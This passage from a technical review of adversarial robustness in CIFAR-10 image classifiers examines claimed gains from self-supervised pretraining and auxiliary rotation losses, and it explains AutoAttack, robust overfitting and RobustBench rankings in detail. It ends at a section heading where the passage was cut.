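Fine-tuning all the weights with ordinary training leaves a robust accuracy of 0.00%, whether or not the pretraining was adversarial. Ordinary training doesn't reward resistance to attack, and the clean accuracy of 93 to 95% shows that the network reached the usual non-robust solution. A robustly pretrained network that someone downloads and fine-tunes in the normal way will likely lose its robustness.

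Freezing the pretrained blocks preserves some robustness. With ordinary training of the remaining layers, robust accuracy is 18.22% for rotation and much lower for Selfie and jigsaw. Adversarial training of those layers raises the rotation network's robust accuracy to 45.10%, only about two points below the baseline, even though three of its four blocks were trained without class labels. This is the best evidence in the study that a self-supervised task can teach robust features useful for classification.

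Chen and colleagues report no frozen network with ordinary pretraining, so it is less clear how much of the 45.10% comes from adversarial pretraining. The nearest comparison is the smoothing experiment, where the frozen rotation network reached 34.23%, about 11 points lower, and the frozen Selfie network was 7 points below its adversarially pretrained counterpart. For jigsaw, smoothing was slightly better. Adversarial pretraining therefore produces more robust features for rotation and Selfie, but full adversarial fine-tuning removes the advantage.

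The method's results in later comparisons depend on the kind of fine-tuning. *Diffusion Models are Robust Pretrainers* (2025) compares against the frozen networks with ordinary fine-tuning and lists robust accuracies of 6%, 18% and 3%, the weakest non-zero results in the original table. In *When Does Contrastive Learning Preserve Adversarial Robustness from Pretraining to Finetuning?*, Fan, Liu and colleagues (2021) tested a version pretrained on all three tasks, using the smaller ResNet-18. After full adversarial fine-tuning, it scored 48.13% under AutoAttack, compared with 46.19% for a supervised baseline. With all the pretrained layers frozen and an ordinary linear classifier on top, it scored only 16.07%, while features from supervised adversarial training scored 42.22%.

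*Adversarial Robustness of Discriminative Self-Supervised Learning in Vision* (Çağatan, Tal and Gürsoy, 2025) compared seven self-supervised networks with one trained on labels, all trained on ImageNet without adversarial examples. The self-supervised networks were generally more robust on ImageNet, and also on new datasets when only a linear classifier was trained on frozen features. Fine-tuning all the weights narrowed the gap considerably.

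They also checked whether a network's vulnerability on ImageNet predicted its vulnerability after transfer. For attacks that compute a separate perturbation for each image, the rank correlation was 0.79 with frozen features and 0.12 after fine-tuning. For universal perturbations, which use one pattern to fool the network on many images, it was still 0.88 after fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning seems to remove most of what pretraining contributed against the per-image attacks relevant here, but to leave some weaknesses to universal perturbations in place.

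The CIFAR-10 results in the same study don't fit that summary. Under the single-step attack, the supervised network was the most robust of the eight with frozen features, at 42.8%, and the least robust after fine-tuning, at 62.3%. A single-step attack is a weak test, so these results may be weak evidence about robustness to PGD. The study also did not use adversarial fine-tuning. It supports the general point that fine-tuning can undo pretraining, but not any particular estimate of the gain that Chen and colleagues reported.

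### One network pretrained on three tasks

Chen and colleagues used ensembles in two different ways. One of them, ensemble pretraining, still produces a single classifier. The three tasks share the first three blocks, and each has its own head and its own attack:

$$\min_{\theta,\{\phi_i\}}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\left[\max_{\|\delta_i\|_\infty \le \epsilon}\; \sum_{i=1}^{3} L_i(\theta, \phi_i, x+\delta_i) + \lambda\, g\right], \qquad g = \log\det(G^\top G)$$

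Here $\theta$ stands for the shared weights, $\phi_i$ for the head of task $i$, and $\delta_i$ for the perturbation against that task. Each column of $G$ is the gradient of one task's loss with respect to the pixels, scaled to length 1. The term $g$ measures how much these gradients differ in direction.

With two tasks, let $c$ be the cosine of the angle between the gradients. Then

$$G^\top G = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & c \\ c & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad g = \log(1 - c^2)$$

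Suppose an image has only two pixels, and the gradient is (1, 0) for the rotation loss and (0.6, 0.8) for the jigsaw loss. Both gradients have length 1, their cosine $c$ is 0.6, and $g = \log(1 - c^2) = \log 0.64 = -0.45$. If the jigsaw gradient were (0, 1), the cosine would be 0 and $g$ would be 0, its maximum. At a cosine of 0.9, $g$ is −1.66, at 0.99 it is −3.92, and it falls without limit as the gradients line up. Because $g$ depends only on the square of $c$, opposite gradients count as just as similar as identical ones.

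If all three tasks had the same gradient, their attacks would push the image in the same direction, and the shared layers would learn to resist only that direction. The diversity term makes the attack search for perturbations at which the gradients differ, so training exposes the shared layers to a wider range of attacks. However, in the formula as printed, the outer minimization acts on the same expression, and the plus sign in front of $g$ makes it favor weights that align the gradients, which is the opposite of the stated aim.

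It is also unclear how much effect the term can have. Two random directions in the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image have a typical cosine of about 0.02, and $g$ is practically zero at that value. Gradients that pass through shared layers are probably less independent than random directions, but the paper reports no cosines from before or after training.

The results after full adversarial fine-tuning were as follows.

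| Adversarial pretraining | Clean accuracy (%) | Robust accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Selfie alone | 86.02 | 51.05 |
| Rotation alone | 85.66 | 50.40 |
| Jigsaw alone | 83.74 | 48.83 |
| All three, λ = 0 | 84.44 | 49.53 |
| All three, with the diversity term | 83.00 | 52.22 |

Combining the tasks without the diversity term gave a worse result than Selfie or rotation alone. Adding the term raised robust accuracy by 2.69 points, putting it 1.17 points above Selfie alone, but lowered clean accuracy by 3.02 points. That is a large loss for the gain, and adjusting the weight in TRADES can produce a similar trade-off. A fair test would compare the two kinds of pretraining at the same clean accuracy. Chen and colleagues also chose λ by a grid search, which gave this version more chances to produce a good result than the single-task versions had.

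### Three networks averaged

The 3.59-point gain in the abstract comes from the other kind of ensemble, which averages the predicted probabilities of three complete classifiers at test time. One was adversarially pretrained on Selfie, one on rotation and one on jigsaw, and each then went through full adversarial fine-tuning separately. The ensemble reached 86.04% clean and 54.64% robust accuracy, compared with 86.02% and 51.05% for the Selfie network alone. A later evaluation with AutoAttack put the ensemble's robust accuracy about three points lower.

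This number appears in the abstract right after the idea of combining several pretraining tasks, so a reader could easily attribute it to ensemble pretraining, which gained only 1.17 points. The averaged version also takes three times the computation per prediction.

Averaging the networks' predictions can help for reasons unrelated to pretraining. Suppose a perturbed photograph of a dog fools one network, which gives "cat" a probability of 0.6 and "dog" 0.3, while the other two networks give the reverse. The average is 0.5 for "dog" and 0.4 for "cat", so the ensemble is still right. To fool it, an attacker needs a single perturbation that moves the average far enough. Three networks that differ only in their random starting weights could offer the same kind of protection.

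The necessary control is therefore an average of three networks given ordinary adversarial training from random weights. The main paper doesn't include this control, and unless one of the other ensembles in its supplement does, the study can't separate the effect of using different tasks from that of using three networks. The averaged model is 4.5 points more robust than its members are on average. If three networks without pretraining gained as much from averaging, they would reach about 52%, and pretraining would account for only the remaining three points or so.

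The results for pairs of networks look more like a general effect of averaging. Each pair beats the mean of its two members by a similar amount:

| Pair | Mean of the two networks (%) | Averaged predictions (%) | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jigsaw and rotation | 49.6 | 53.08 | 3.5 |
| Jigsaw and Selfie | 49.9 | 53.32 | 3.4 |
| Rotation and Selfie | 50.7 | 53.83 | 3.1 |

No pair stands out, as one might if its tasks complemented each other especially well. The best pair is the one whose two members are the most robust individually. Using different tasks could still help, since all three could differ from one another equally, but this result isn't evidence that it does.

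Chen and colleagues argue more directly for diversity using transferred attacks, in which they computed adversarial examples against one network and tested them on the others. Examples made for the Selfie network fooled it on 48.95% of the test images, the rotation network on 38.92% and the jigsaw network on 38.96%. The rotation and jigsaw networks were fooled at almost the same rate, but on partly different images. Their diagram shows that 14.09% of the successes fooled only one of these two networks and 14.00% fooled only the other.

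These percentages match the success rates if they are shares of the examples that fooled at least one of the two networks. If so, 72% of those examples fooled both, so the networks share most of their weaknesses. The count also includes images that a network gets wrong without any attack, about 14% of the test set for the rotation network, so some of the difference between the networks may be ordinary mistakes on different photographs.

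This experiment also needs a baseline, because two networks pretrained on the same task from different random weights would disagree on some examples too. The result would show that different tasks produce different weaknesses only if those networks disagreed on clearly less than 28% of examples.

### Pretraining compared with joint rotation training

Chen and colleagues compared adversarial rotation pretraining, followed by full adversarial fine-tuning, with the joint training of Hendrycks and colleagues. Pretraining gave 1.97 points more clean accuracy and 0.74 points less robust accuracy. Given the pretrained network's scores, the jointly trained network must have reached about 83.7% clean and 51.1% robust accuracy. It was therefore at least as robust as the best network pretrained on a single task, and its robust accuracy was close to four points above that of the baseline without self-supervision.

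Ordinary rotation pretraining may be the better alternative to joint training. It reached 86.66% clean and 50.95% robust accuracy, so it was almost as robust as the joint method and about three points more accurate on clean images. It also needs no adversarial examples until fine-tuning begins.

The pretrained network did better by 1.03 to 6.53 points on all 12 "unforeseen" attacks, which neither network had been trained against. Some of this improvement probably comes from its higher accuracy on unmodified images, since a two-point lead there would help under any mild attack. The larger gains are harder to explain that way. They suggest that joint training fits the network more closely to the particular attack used in training, although comparing a single pair of networks isn't enough to establish this.

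The two methods can be combined, since a network can start from pretrained weights and keep a rotation loss during fine-tuning. Their robust accuracies under PGD differ by less than a percentage point, so on these results the choice between them depends mostly on how much computation each requires and how much clean accuracy matters.

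## The published gains under stronger attacks and better baselines

Hendrycks et al. and Chen et al. both measured robustness with PGD on the ordinary classification loss and compared their methods with baselines they had trained themselves. Either choice can exaggerate a gain, because a weak attack misses adversarial examples and a poorly trained baseline is easy to beat. AutoAttack lowered the robust accuracy of Chen et al.'s three-network model by about three points, roughly as much as it did for ordinary adversarial training, so the baselines look like the more serious problem.

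### Why PGD can stop too early

Hendrycks and colleagues measured the same robust accuracy with 20 and 100 steps of PGD and concluded that the attack had converged. Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein, who introduced AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks*, give two reasons to doubt that this check is enough to establish robustness.

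One weakness of PGD is its fixed step size. When PGD was run for 1,000 steps at seven different step sizes on networks from Mądry and colleagues and from the TRADES paper, the loss usually levelled off after a few steps. An attack that adjusted its own step size reached a higher loss on the same images. Equal scores at 20 and 100 steps therefore show that PGD has stopped making progress, but adversarial examples may still exist.

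The other is the loss. A network's last layer gives each class a raw score, or logit, and the softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities $p_i$. For an image of class $y$, the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) and its gradient are

$$\mathrm{CE} = -z_y + \log\sum_j e^{z_j}, \qquad \nabla_x \mathrm{CE} = (p_y - 1)\,\nabla_x z_y + \sum_{i\neq y} p_i\,\nabla_x z_i$$

Suppose a photograph of a dog gets logits of 3 for dog, 1 for cat, 0 for horse and −1 for deer. The probabilities are 0.83, 0.11, 0.04 and 0.02. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change the network's predictions, because the largest logit is still the largest. But the probability of "cat" falls to about $10^{-87}$, which is too small for 32-bit arithmetic, so the computer rounds it to zero and the probability of "dog" to one. Every term of the gradient is then zero, and PGD never leaves its starting point.

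Croce and Hein found a case of this. One CIFAR-10 network had an accuracy of 81.30% on clean test images and 79.67% even under their improved version of PGD, run on cross-entropy, but only 40.22% under the full AutoAttack. When they divided the network's logits by a large constant before attacking, ordinary PGD also gave a much more accurate estimate of its robustness.

Adversarially trained networks are unlikely to fail in this extreme way. In their paper on RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust classifiers, Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2021) found that most of these networks are underconfident, so their predicted probabilities seldom get close enough to one for the gradient to vanish.

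A milder failure can still affect them. The gradient weights each wrong class by its probability, so in the example "cat" gets almost three times the weight of "horse". If the allowed range contains an image the network would classify as a horse but none it would classify as a cat, PGD may still move toward "cat" and get stuck at the edge of the range, where the loss no longer rises. The image then counts as robust although an adversarial example exists. This is probably part of why attacking each wrong class separately works better. On the TRADES network, the improved PGD left an accuracy of 55.28% with cross-entropy and 53.10% when it targeted the nine wrong classes one at a time.

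### The four attacks in AutoAttack

AutoAttack runs four attacks with fixed settings, so nobody has to tune it for a new defence.

It begins with adaptive PGD (APGD) on cross-entropy. Each update mixes the ordinary PGD step with the previous move:

$$u^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + \eta^t\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_x L(x^t))\right)$$

$$x^{t+1} = \Pi_\epsilon\left(x^t + 0.75\,(u^{t+1} - x^t) + 0.25\,(x^t - x^{t-1})\right)$$

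If a pixel value has just risen from 100 to 104 and a step of 4 would now take it back to 100, the value moves to 102 instead. This reduces the jumping back and forth that a large step size causes.

The step size η starts at 2ε, which is 16/255 at the usual setting and spans the whole allowed range. In a run of 100 steps, the attack checks whether to halve the step size at steps 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. It does so if fewer than 75% of the steps since the last check raised the loss (fewer than 17 of the first 22, for example), or if the last check left the step size unchanged and the best loss hasn't improved since. After each halving, the search restarts from the best point found so far. The attack can therefore explore the allowed range with large steps early on, then use smaller steps to raise the loss further near the best point.

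The next attack uses the same procedure with a different loss. The difference-of-logits ratio (DLR) is

$$\mathrm{DLR} = \frac{\max_{i\neq y} z_i - z_y}{s_1 - s_3}$$

where $s_1$ is the largest logit, $s_2$ the second largest, and so on. For the dog photograph this is (1 − 3)/(3 − 0), or −0.67. Multiplying every logit by 100 multiplies the top and bottom equally, so the value stays at −0.67 and the gradient does not vanish. The loss lies between −1 and 0 while the network is right and becomes positive once the network gets the image wrong.

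AutoAttack uses a targeted version, which tries to reach a chosen wrong class $t$:

$$\mathrm{DLR}_t = \frac{z_t - z_y}{s_1 - \tfrac{1}{2}(s_3 + s_4)}$$

The denominator has to change because the target may be the third-ranked class. With "horse" as the target, the old denominator would give (0 − 3)/(3 − 0), which stays at −1 as long as the ranking holds, so the attack would have no gradient to follow. The new denominator is 3.5 and gives −0.86, which the attack can raise. On CIFAR-10, the attack tries all nine wrong classes as targets.

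On average, the choice of loss mattered more than the step size. Across the 43 networks that Croce and Hein tested for ℓ∞ robustness, average robust accuracy was 54.84% under the best standard version of PGD on cross-entropy and 54.00% under APGD on the same loss. Switching APGD to the untargeted DLR loss lowered the average to 48.53%, though much of that drop came from a few networks on which cross-entropy fails badly.

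FAB, the third attack, looks for the smallest change that alters the prediction, then checks whether it is within ε. It treats the network as linear near the current image. For a linear network, the smallest ℓ∞ change that closes a gap between two logits is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute slopes. The dog photograph has a gap of 2 between "dog" and "cat". If the absolute slopes add up to 80, with pixel values on a 0–1 scale, changing each value by 0.025 would close the gap. This is about 6.4/255, within the limit of 8/255. Real networks aren't linear, so FAB repeats the calculation at each new point, again for nine target classes.

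Square Attack, the fourth, uses no gradients. It tries random square-shaped changes to the image, with up to 5,000 queries to the network, and uses only the output scores to keep the changes that push the network towards a misclassification. It matters most when a defence has made the gradients useless.

An image counts as robust only if all four attacks fail on it. In practice, each attack runs only on the images that the earlier attacks failed on. Croce and colleagues give an example with 50 images and a shortened version of AutoAttack. Before the attacks, the network classifies 46 images correctly. APGD on cross-entropy fools it on 19, which leaves 27, and APGD on the DLR loss fools it on one more. Robust accuracy is 26 out of 50, or 52%, compared with 58% under a simple PGD attack.

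The next table gives each network's accuracy, in percent, under each attack run on its own. The last network uses k-winners-take-all, a defence that keeps only the largest activations in a layer, which makes the network's output jump instead of changing smoothly.

| Network | APGD, cross-entropy | APGD, targeted DLR | FAB | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | 44.75 | 44.28 | 44.75 | 53.10 | 44.04 |
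| TRADES | 55.28 | 53.10 | 53.45 | 59.43 | 53.08 |
| k-winners-take-all | 39.99 | 32.34 | 79.28 | 20.44 | 18.50 |

On the two adversarially trained networks, targeted DLR alone produces almost all the successful attacks. On k-winners-take-all, FAB fools the network on no images, and Square Attack reveals most of the weakness.

AutoAttack can still overestimate robustness. Croce and colleagues lowered the k-winners-take-all network's robust accuracy from 18.50% to 7.40% by running Square Attack with 30 restarts instead of one. AutoAttack now prints a warning when Square Attack reduces the robust accuracy left by the gradient-based attacks by more than 0.2 points. *Practical Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness via Adaptive Auto Attack* (2022) reports lower robust accuracy than existing methods on nearly 50 defences, so an AutoAttack score is best read as a fairly tight upper limit on robust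 accuracy.

### The self-supervised models under AutoAttack

Chen and colleagues reported 54.64% robust accuracy for the average of their three pretrained networks. Croce and Hein (2020) give 51.56% for the same model on the results page for their *AutoAttack* code, and RobustBench has the same figure. RobustBench lists no stronger attack on the model, though it gives the reliability of the evaluation as "unknown".

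The table below compares this drop with others on the results page. *Robustness* is a software library that includes an adversarially trained ResNet-50. The last two rows show alternative forms of adversarial training, which lost about 40% and 50% of their reported accuracy.

| Model | Reported (%) | AutoAttack (%) | Fall (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, three networks | 54.64 | 51.56 | 3.08 |
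| Mądry and colleagues | 47.04 | 44.04 | 3.00 |
| TRADES | 56.43 | 53.08 | 3.35 |
| *Robustness* library | 53.29 | 49.25 | 4.04 |
| Feature scattering | 60.6 | 36.64 | 23.96 |
| Bilateral adversarial training | 58.6 | 29.35 | 29.25 |

The reported figures come from different attacks, and sometimes from only part of the test set, so small differences between the drops in robust accuracy mean little. But defences tended to lose either a few points or a great many. The original AutoAttack paper tested 28 CIFAR-10 networks at or very near the usual epsilon. Eight lost more than 20 points, two lost between 11 and 16, and the other 18 lost less than 6, except for one that gained 0.03. Chen and colleagues' model clearly belongs with the 18, so its robustness is mostly real.

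It is still unclear how much of the gain over the baseline is real, because the results page has no AutoAttack score for the baseline. If the baseline also lost three points, it would score about 44%, and the three-network model would still lead by more than seven points. We also still don't know how much of that lead comes from averaging three networks.

Neither the results page nor RobustBench has an entry for the 2019 rotation model or for any of Chen and colleagues' single networks. Both have a 2019 entry by Hendrycks and coauthors that is easy to mistake for the rotation model, but it comes from *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty*, a different paper with a very similar title. That paper pretrained a larger network on a separate labelled dataset, so the network's drop in robust accuracy from 57.4% to 54.92% is not evidence about self-supervision.

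The closest available result for a single network comes from Fan and colleagues, who pretrained a ResNet-18 on all three of Chen and colleagues' tasks and reported a gain of 1.94 points under AutoAttack. Chen and colleagues reported a gain of 5.00 points under PGD for their own version on a ResNet-50. The networks and baselines also differ, so the stronger attack may not explain the smaller gain.

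An addition to training can change how much PGD overestimates robustness, so it would be risky to subtract three points from both the rotation model and its baseline and assume that the 5.6-point gain survives. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues, 2026) compared eight additions to an adversarially trained ResNet-18, most of them small modules that modify its internal activations. The paper's own module gained 9.5 points under 20-step PGD and 3.0 under AutoAttack. Two older additions gained 0.9 and 2.2 points under PGD but lost 0.9 and 0.6 under AutoAttack. Two others gained slightly more under AutoAttack than under PGD.

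These eight show that the PGD gain is a poor predictor of the AutoAttack gain, even when the baseline and the training procedure are the same. None of them is a self-supervised auxiliary task, so we can't predict from them what would happen to rotation prediction. The gradient-free SPSA check by Hendrycks and colleagues makes a total collapse unlikely, but it can't rule out a loss of several points.

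### Robust overfitting and the baselines

Rice, Wong and Kolter (2020), in *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning*, repeated the CIFAR-10 experiment of Mądry and colleagues and measured test accuracy under ten-step PGD throughout training. Robust accuracy peaked at 56.8% shortly after the first learning rate cut, at epoch 100. It fell to 48.6% by the end of training, while robust accuracy on the training images kept rising, a pattern called robust overfitting. A lower learning rate lets the network fit the training images more closely, and after a brief improvement, most of what it learns about resisting attacks applies only to those images.

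Early stopping, which means using the network saved near the peak, therefore added 8.2 points in that experiment. Hendrycks and colleagues reported a smaller gain of 5.6 points for rotation prediction, and Chen and colleagues reported 3.83 for their best single-task pretraining. Rice and colleagues concluded that early stopping alone could match the gains of nearly all recent improvements to adversarial training. They also found that no standard regularizer or data augmentation method they tried did much better on its own than early stopping. This raises doubts about self-supervised tasks, which their supporters also describe as regularizers.

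Chen and colleagues' baseline of 47.22%, taken from epoch 99 of 100, appears to come from an overfitted network. They chose it by clean accuracy, which tends to keep rising slowly while robust accuracy falls. The result is also close to the 48.6% that Rice and colleagues measured at the end of training, although with a different network.

The *Robustness* library's ResNet-50 is a more direct comparison, since Chen and colleagues also used a ResNet-50. It was trained with plain adversarial training, without a self-supervised task or extra data. In Croce and Hein's tests, it correctly classified 51.72% of the test images under 100 steps of APGD on cross-entropy, which is normally a stronger attack than the 20-step PGD that Chen and colleagues used. It was therefore probably at least four and a half points more robust than their baseline. It also did slightly better than their best network pretrained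 on a single task, which scored 51.05% against the weaker attack, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 87.03% compared with 86.02%.

Under the full AutoAttack, the three averaged networks beat this single ResNet-50 by only 2.3 points. Averaging just two networks added more than three points in Chen and colleagues' experiments, so a better baseline could account for the whole benefit of pretraining. However, the two groups' training settings and versions of the ResNet-50 may differ in other ways, and pretraining might still improve the better baseline. Fan and colleagues' gain of about two points is some evidence that it does.

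The 44.8% baseline of Hendrycks and colleagues is less suspect. They lowered the learning rate along a cosine curve and describe no rule for choosing a checkpoint, so they most likely tested the final network, where robust overfitting would lower robust accuracy the most. But their Wide ResNet 40-2 has only about 2 million weights, against about 46 million in the Wide ResNet 34-10 that Croce and Hein tested for Mądry and colleagues, and a small network has less capacity to memorize its training set. The larger network kept 44.75% accuracy under APGD on cross-entropy, almost the same as the small baseline under PGD, so 44.8% is not suspiciously low for a network of this size.

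By the same reasoning, rotation prediction's 50.4% is impressive for such a small network, if it holds up under AutoAttack. A late checkpoint could still have lowered the baseline's score by a few points, and the published results don't show whether it did.

Differences in how well people carried out plain adversarial training are at least as large as the gains in dispute:

| Plain adversarial training | Network | Clean accuracy (%) | AutoAttack (%) |
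|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues | Wide ResNet 34-10 | 87.14 | 44.04 |
| *Robustness* library | ResNet-50 | 87.03 | 49.25 |
| Rice and colleagues, early-stopped | Wide ResNet 34-20 | 85.34 | 53.42 |

Network size probably explains some of the 9.4-point range, but not all of it, since the ResNet-50 is the smallest of the three networks and comes second. The early-stopped network beats Chen and colleagues' three-network model by 1.86 points, but it has roughly 185 million weights, while three ResNet-50s have about 70 million in total. A large network can therefore reach a higher score without a second task, but given the difference in size, we can't conclude from this comparison that early stopping is better than self-supervised pretraining.

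### RobustBench in 2025 and 2026

RobustBench replaced the AutoAttack results page as the field's leaderboard. Croce and colleagues accept only classifiers that have useful gradients, always give the same answer for the same image, and run no optimization while classifying it. Defences that break these rules often make standard attacks fail without making the classifier more robust, so testing them requires attacks designed for each defence. The maintainers run AutoAttack on submitted networks themselves, and they also publish results from other attacks when these show lower robust accuracy.

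In April 2026, the top RobustBench entry for CIFAR-10 at 8/255 had 73.71% robust accuracy and 93.68% clean accuracy. It comes from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, by Bartoldson and colleagues (2024), who trained a very large network with an additional 300 million synthetic images. That is 6,000 times the 50,000 images in the CIFAR-10 training set.

*MeanSparse*, by Amini and colleagues (2024), is second with 73.10%. It takes the winning network and adds an operation that suppresses small variations in its features. Under AutoAttack alone, this version scored 75.28%, which would have put it first. An attack that replaced the added operation with a smoother approximation when computing gradients reduced the score to 73.10%.

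The same two papers held the top places when *Efficient Robustness Evaluation via Constraint Relaxation* appeared in 2025. No entry on the 2026 leaderboard was published after 2024. Slow testing may be one reason, since evaluating the top two networks takes about 115 and 177 hours.

Every classifier in the first 37 places used additional real or synthetic images. The best one without them, from a 2024 paper on data filtering, is in 38th place with 58.09%. It uses the same Wide ResNet 34-20 design as Rice and colleagues' early-stopped network, so four years of better training methods added 4.67 points at that size. Bartoldson and colleagues' larger network and synthetic images added another 15.6 points.

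Some of that lead may be inflated. In *Rethinking RobustBench*, Pan, Tang and colleagues investigate whether the synthetic training images raise the scores by closely resembling the test images.

Chen and colleagues' model is the only one of the leaderboard's 99 entries whose title mentions self-supervision. The notes on the leading entries describe synthetic images, larger networks and combinations of networks. Other entries could still use an auxiliary task, since a title doesn't list every loss. Chen and colleagues' model was 22nd of 44 on the last version of the AutoAttack results page and is now 71st on the leaderboard. Even among classifiers trained without additional images, it is 6.5 points behind the best.

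## Where the auxiliary loss enters training

Hendrycks and colleagues reported each robust accuracy as a single number, and Chen and colleagues' results also appear to come from single runs, so it is hard to tell how much of either gain was due to chance. Kucer and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 ten times for each of several ways of adding rotation prediction to adversarial training. Attacking both tasks during training raised average robust accuracy at 8/255 from 46.00% to 46.88%, compared with an apparent gain of 3.42 points in single runs.

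The single runs come from an earlier version of the study, *On visual self-supervision and its effect on model robustness* (2021). The 2022 version added the repeated runs and renamed variants T1, T2 and T3 to T3, T4 and T5, respectively.

### Replacing the photographs or adding a copy

Let $x$ be a photograph of a dog, $y$ its label, and $x_r$ the same photograph rotated by a random angle $r$ (0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees). A prime marks an image that the attack has changed. T0 is plain adversarial training, which minimizes $L_{\text{class}}(x', y)$. The simplest change is to use rotation as plain data augmentation, training on $x_r'$ instead of $x'$, still with the label "dog" and without a rotation head.

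T1 and T2 use the same rotated images but add a rotation head:

$$\mathcal{L}_{T1,T2} = L_{\text{class}}(x_r', y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{rot}}(x_r', r)$$

In T1 the attack raises only the classification loss, and in T2 it raises both losses.

The other three variants keep the upright photograph for the classifier and give the rotation head a separate copy. The copy is clean in T3 and perturbed in T4 and T5:

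$$\mathcal{L}_{T3} = L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{rot}}(x_r, r), \qquad \mathcal{L}_{T4,T5} = L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + \lambda\, L_{\text{rot}}(x_r', r)$$

T4 and T5 differ in what the attack tries to increase, which is

$$L_{\text{class}}(x', y) + w_1\, L_{\text{rot}}(x_r', r)$$

with $w_1 = 0$ in T4 and a positive $w_1$ in T5. Kucer and colleagues call the T5 approach adversarial semi-supervised ensemble training, or ASSET, because the network learns from examples made to fool two classifiers that share most of their layers.

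Under the formula, T4 has $w_1 = 0$, so the attack loss does not depend on the rotated copy. This makes the gradient with respect to that copy zero, and PGD leaves it with only the initial random noise. But the paper's text describes T4 as using the classification loss to attack both images. That would require another term, which the general formula includes but the paper sets to zero in most experiments. T4 may therefore have trained the rotation head on noisy images rather than adversarial ones.

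Each term in T5 depends on only one of the two images, so T5 amounts to two separate attacks. Because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient, the weight $w_1$ on the second term shouldn't matter as long as it is positive. Kucer and colleagues nevertheless report that 0.5 gave the largest gain in robustness. Unless their code differs from the formula or lets images in a batch affect each other, that result probably comes from variation between runs.

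### Ten runs of each variant

The table gives the average accuracy over ten runs, in percent. The numbers in brackets are standard deviations between runs.

| Training | Clean | 3/255 | 5/255 | 8/255 | 10/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0, plain adversarial training | 85.16 | 72.73 | 62.55 | 46.00 (0.79) | 35.83 |
| Rotation as augmentation | 72.54 | 61.90 | 53.70 | 40.68 (0.40) | 32.19 |
| T1, rotated images only, attack on class | 74.60 | 63.60 | 55.04 | 41.34 (0.45) | 32.47 |
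| T2, rotated images only, attack on both | 74.51 | 63.10 | 54.27 | 40.63 (0.59) | 31.79 |
| T3, clean rotated copy | 86.49 | 73.16 | 61.64 | 43.59 (0.77) | 33.03 |
| T4, perturbed rotated copy | 85.90 | 73.95 | 63.27 | 46.23 (0.54) | 35.76 |
| T5, perturbed copy, attack on both | 84.54 | 72.70 | 62.89 | 46.88 (0.54) | 36.80 |

The three methods that replace the upright photographs do badly at every epsilon. Plain rotation augmentation, the control missing from the 2019 adversarial experiments, lowers clean accuracy by 12.6 points and robust accuracy by 5.3. This result rules out the idea that rotated images help simply by adding variety to the training set.

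One reason is that only about a quarter of the training images in these runs are upright, while all the test images are. Ordinary augmentation uses much smaller rotations, for example up to 45 degrees either way.

The classifier also has to predict the same class at every angle, which makes its task harder. Lee, Hwang and Shin (2019) tested this without adversarial examples in *Self-supervised Label Augmentation via Input Transformations*. They trained a network on all four orientations of each photograph, including the upright one, but its CIFAR-10 accuracy fell from 92.39% to 90.44%. Adding a rotation loss on the same images, as in T1, raised it only to 90.79%.

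Handwritten digits illustrate the problem. A linear classifier can separate upright 6s from upright 9s with an error of 0.2%. When the digits are rotated but keep their labels, the error rises to 13%, since a 6 turned upside down looks like a 9. If each combination of digit and angle gets its own label, the error falls to 1.1%.

There are also theoretical reasons to expect rotation and pixel robustness to conflict. *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations* (2019) proves a trade-off between them in a model where a small rotation or shift can move one informative feature to any of several positions. A classifier can ignore all those positions and rely on the remaining features, but it is then vulnerable to ℓ∞ noise. *Can we have it all?* also proves a trade-off in a simple statistical setting.

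However, this conflict doesn't seem to explain these results. Under attack, the network trained with plain adversarial training keeps 54% of its clean accuracy (46.00 out of 85.16), and the one trained on rotated images keeps 56% (40.68 out of 72.54). The second network is less robust because it recognizes fewer images even without an attack.

Attacking both losses helps when the rotation head has its own copy of the image (T5 beats T4 by 0.65 points at 8/255) but hurts when it doesn't (T2 is 0.71 points below T1). In T2, a single perturbation has to fool both heads, so it probably attacks the classifier less effectively. T5 avoids this by using a separate perturbation for each image.

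### The ranking at other epsilons

T3 has the highest clean accuracy, 1.33 points above the baseline, but is 2.41 points less robust at 8/255. Its advantage is gone by 4/255. This pattern resembles the expected result of adversarial training at a smaller epsilon, perhaps because the shared layers use part of their capacity for clean images.

Giving the rotation loss a larger weight λ does not always help. In single runs of T3, raising λ from 0.5 to 2 lowered clean accuracy from its peak of 86.59% to 82.03%, below the 85.46% of plain adversarial training. It also lowered robust accuracy at 8/255 from 44.51% to 38.70%.

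T5 does the reverse of T3. It loses 0.62 points of clean accuracy, matches the baseline at 3/255, and gains most at the largest epsilons (0.97 points at 10/255). Training at a slightly larger epsilon might produce a similar trade-off, but the study doesn't include that comparison.

T4 looks less like a trade-off. It beats the baseline by 0.74 points on clean images and 1.22 points at 3/255, but its advantage almost disappears at 8/255. The gain at 3/255 is more than eight times its standard error, so it is much better established than T5's gain at the usual setting. T4 would be the better choice for an application that only has to withstand small perturbations.

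Kucer and colleagues also added a fourth kind of term to T5, so that the attack on the upright photograph is also optimized to make it look rotated. Going by the formula and the reported weights, this version reached 85.15% clean accuracy and 46.94% at 8/255, which would make it slightly more robust than T5 with no loss of clean accuracy relative to the baseline. But the text attributes the improvement to attacking the rotated copy through the classification loss, which is a different term. The result also came from a search over weights, and the paper gives no standard deviation for it.

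### A gain of 3.42 points or 0.88

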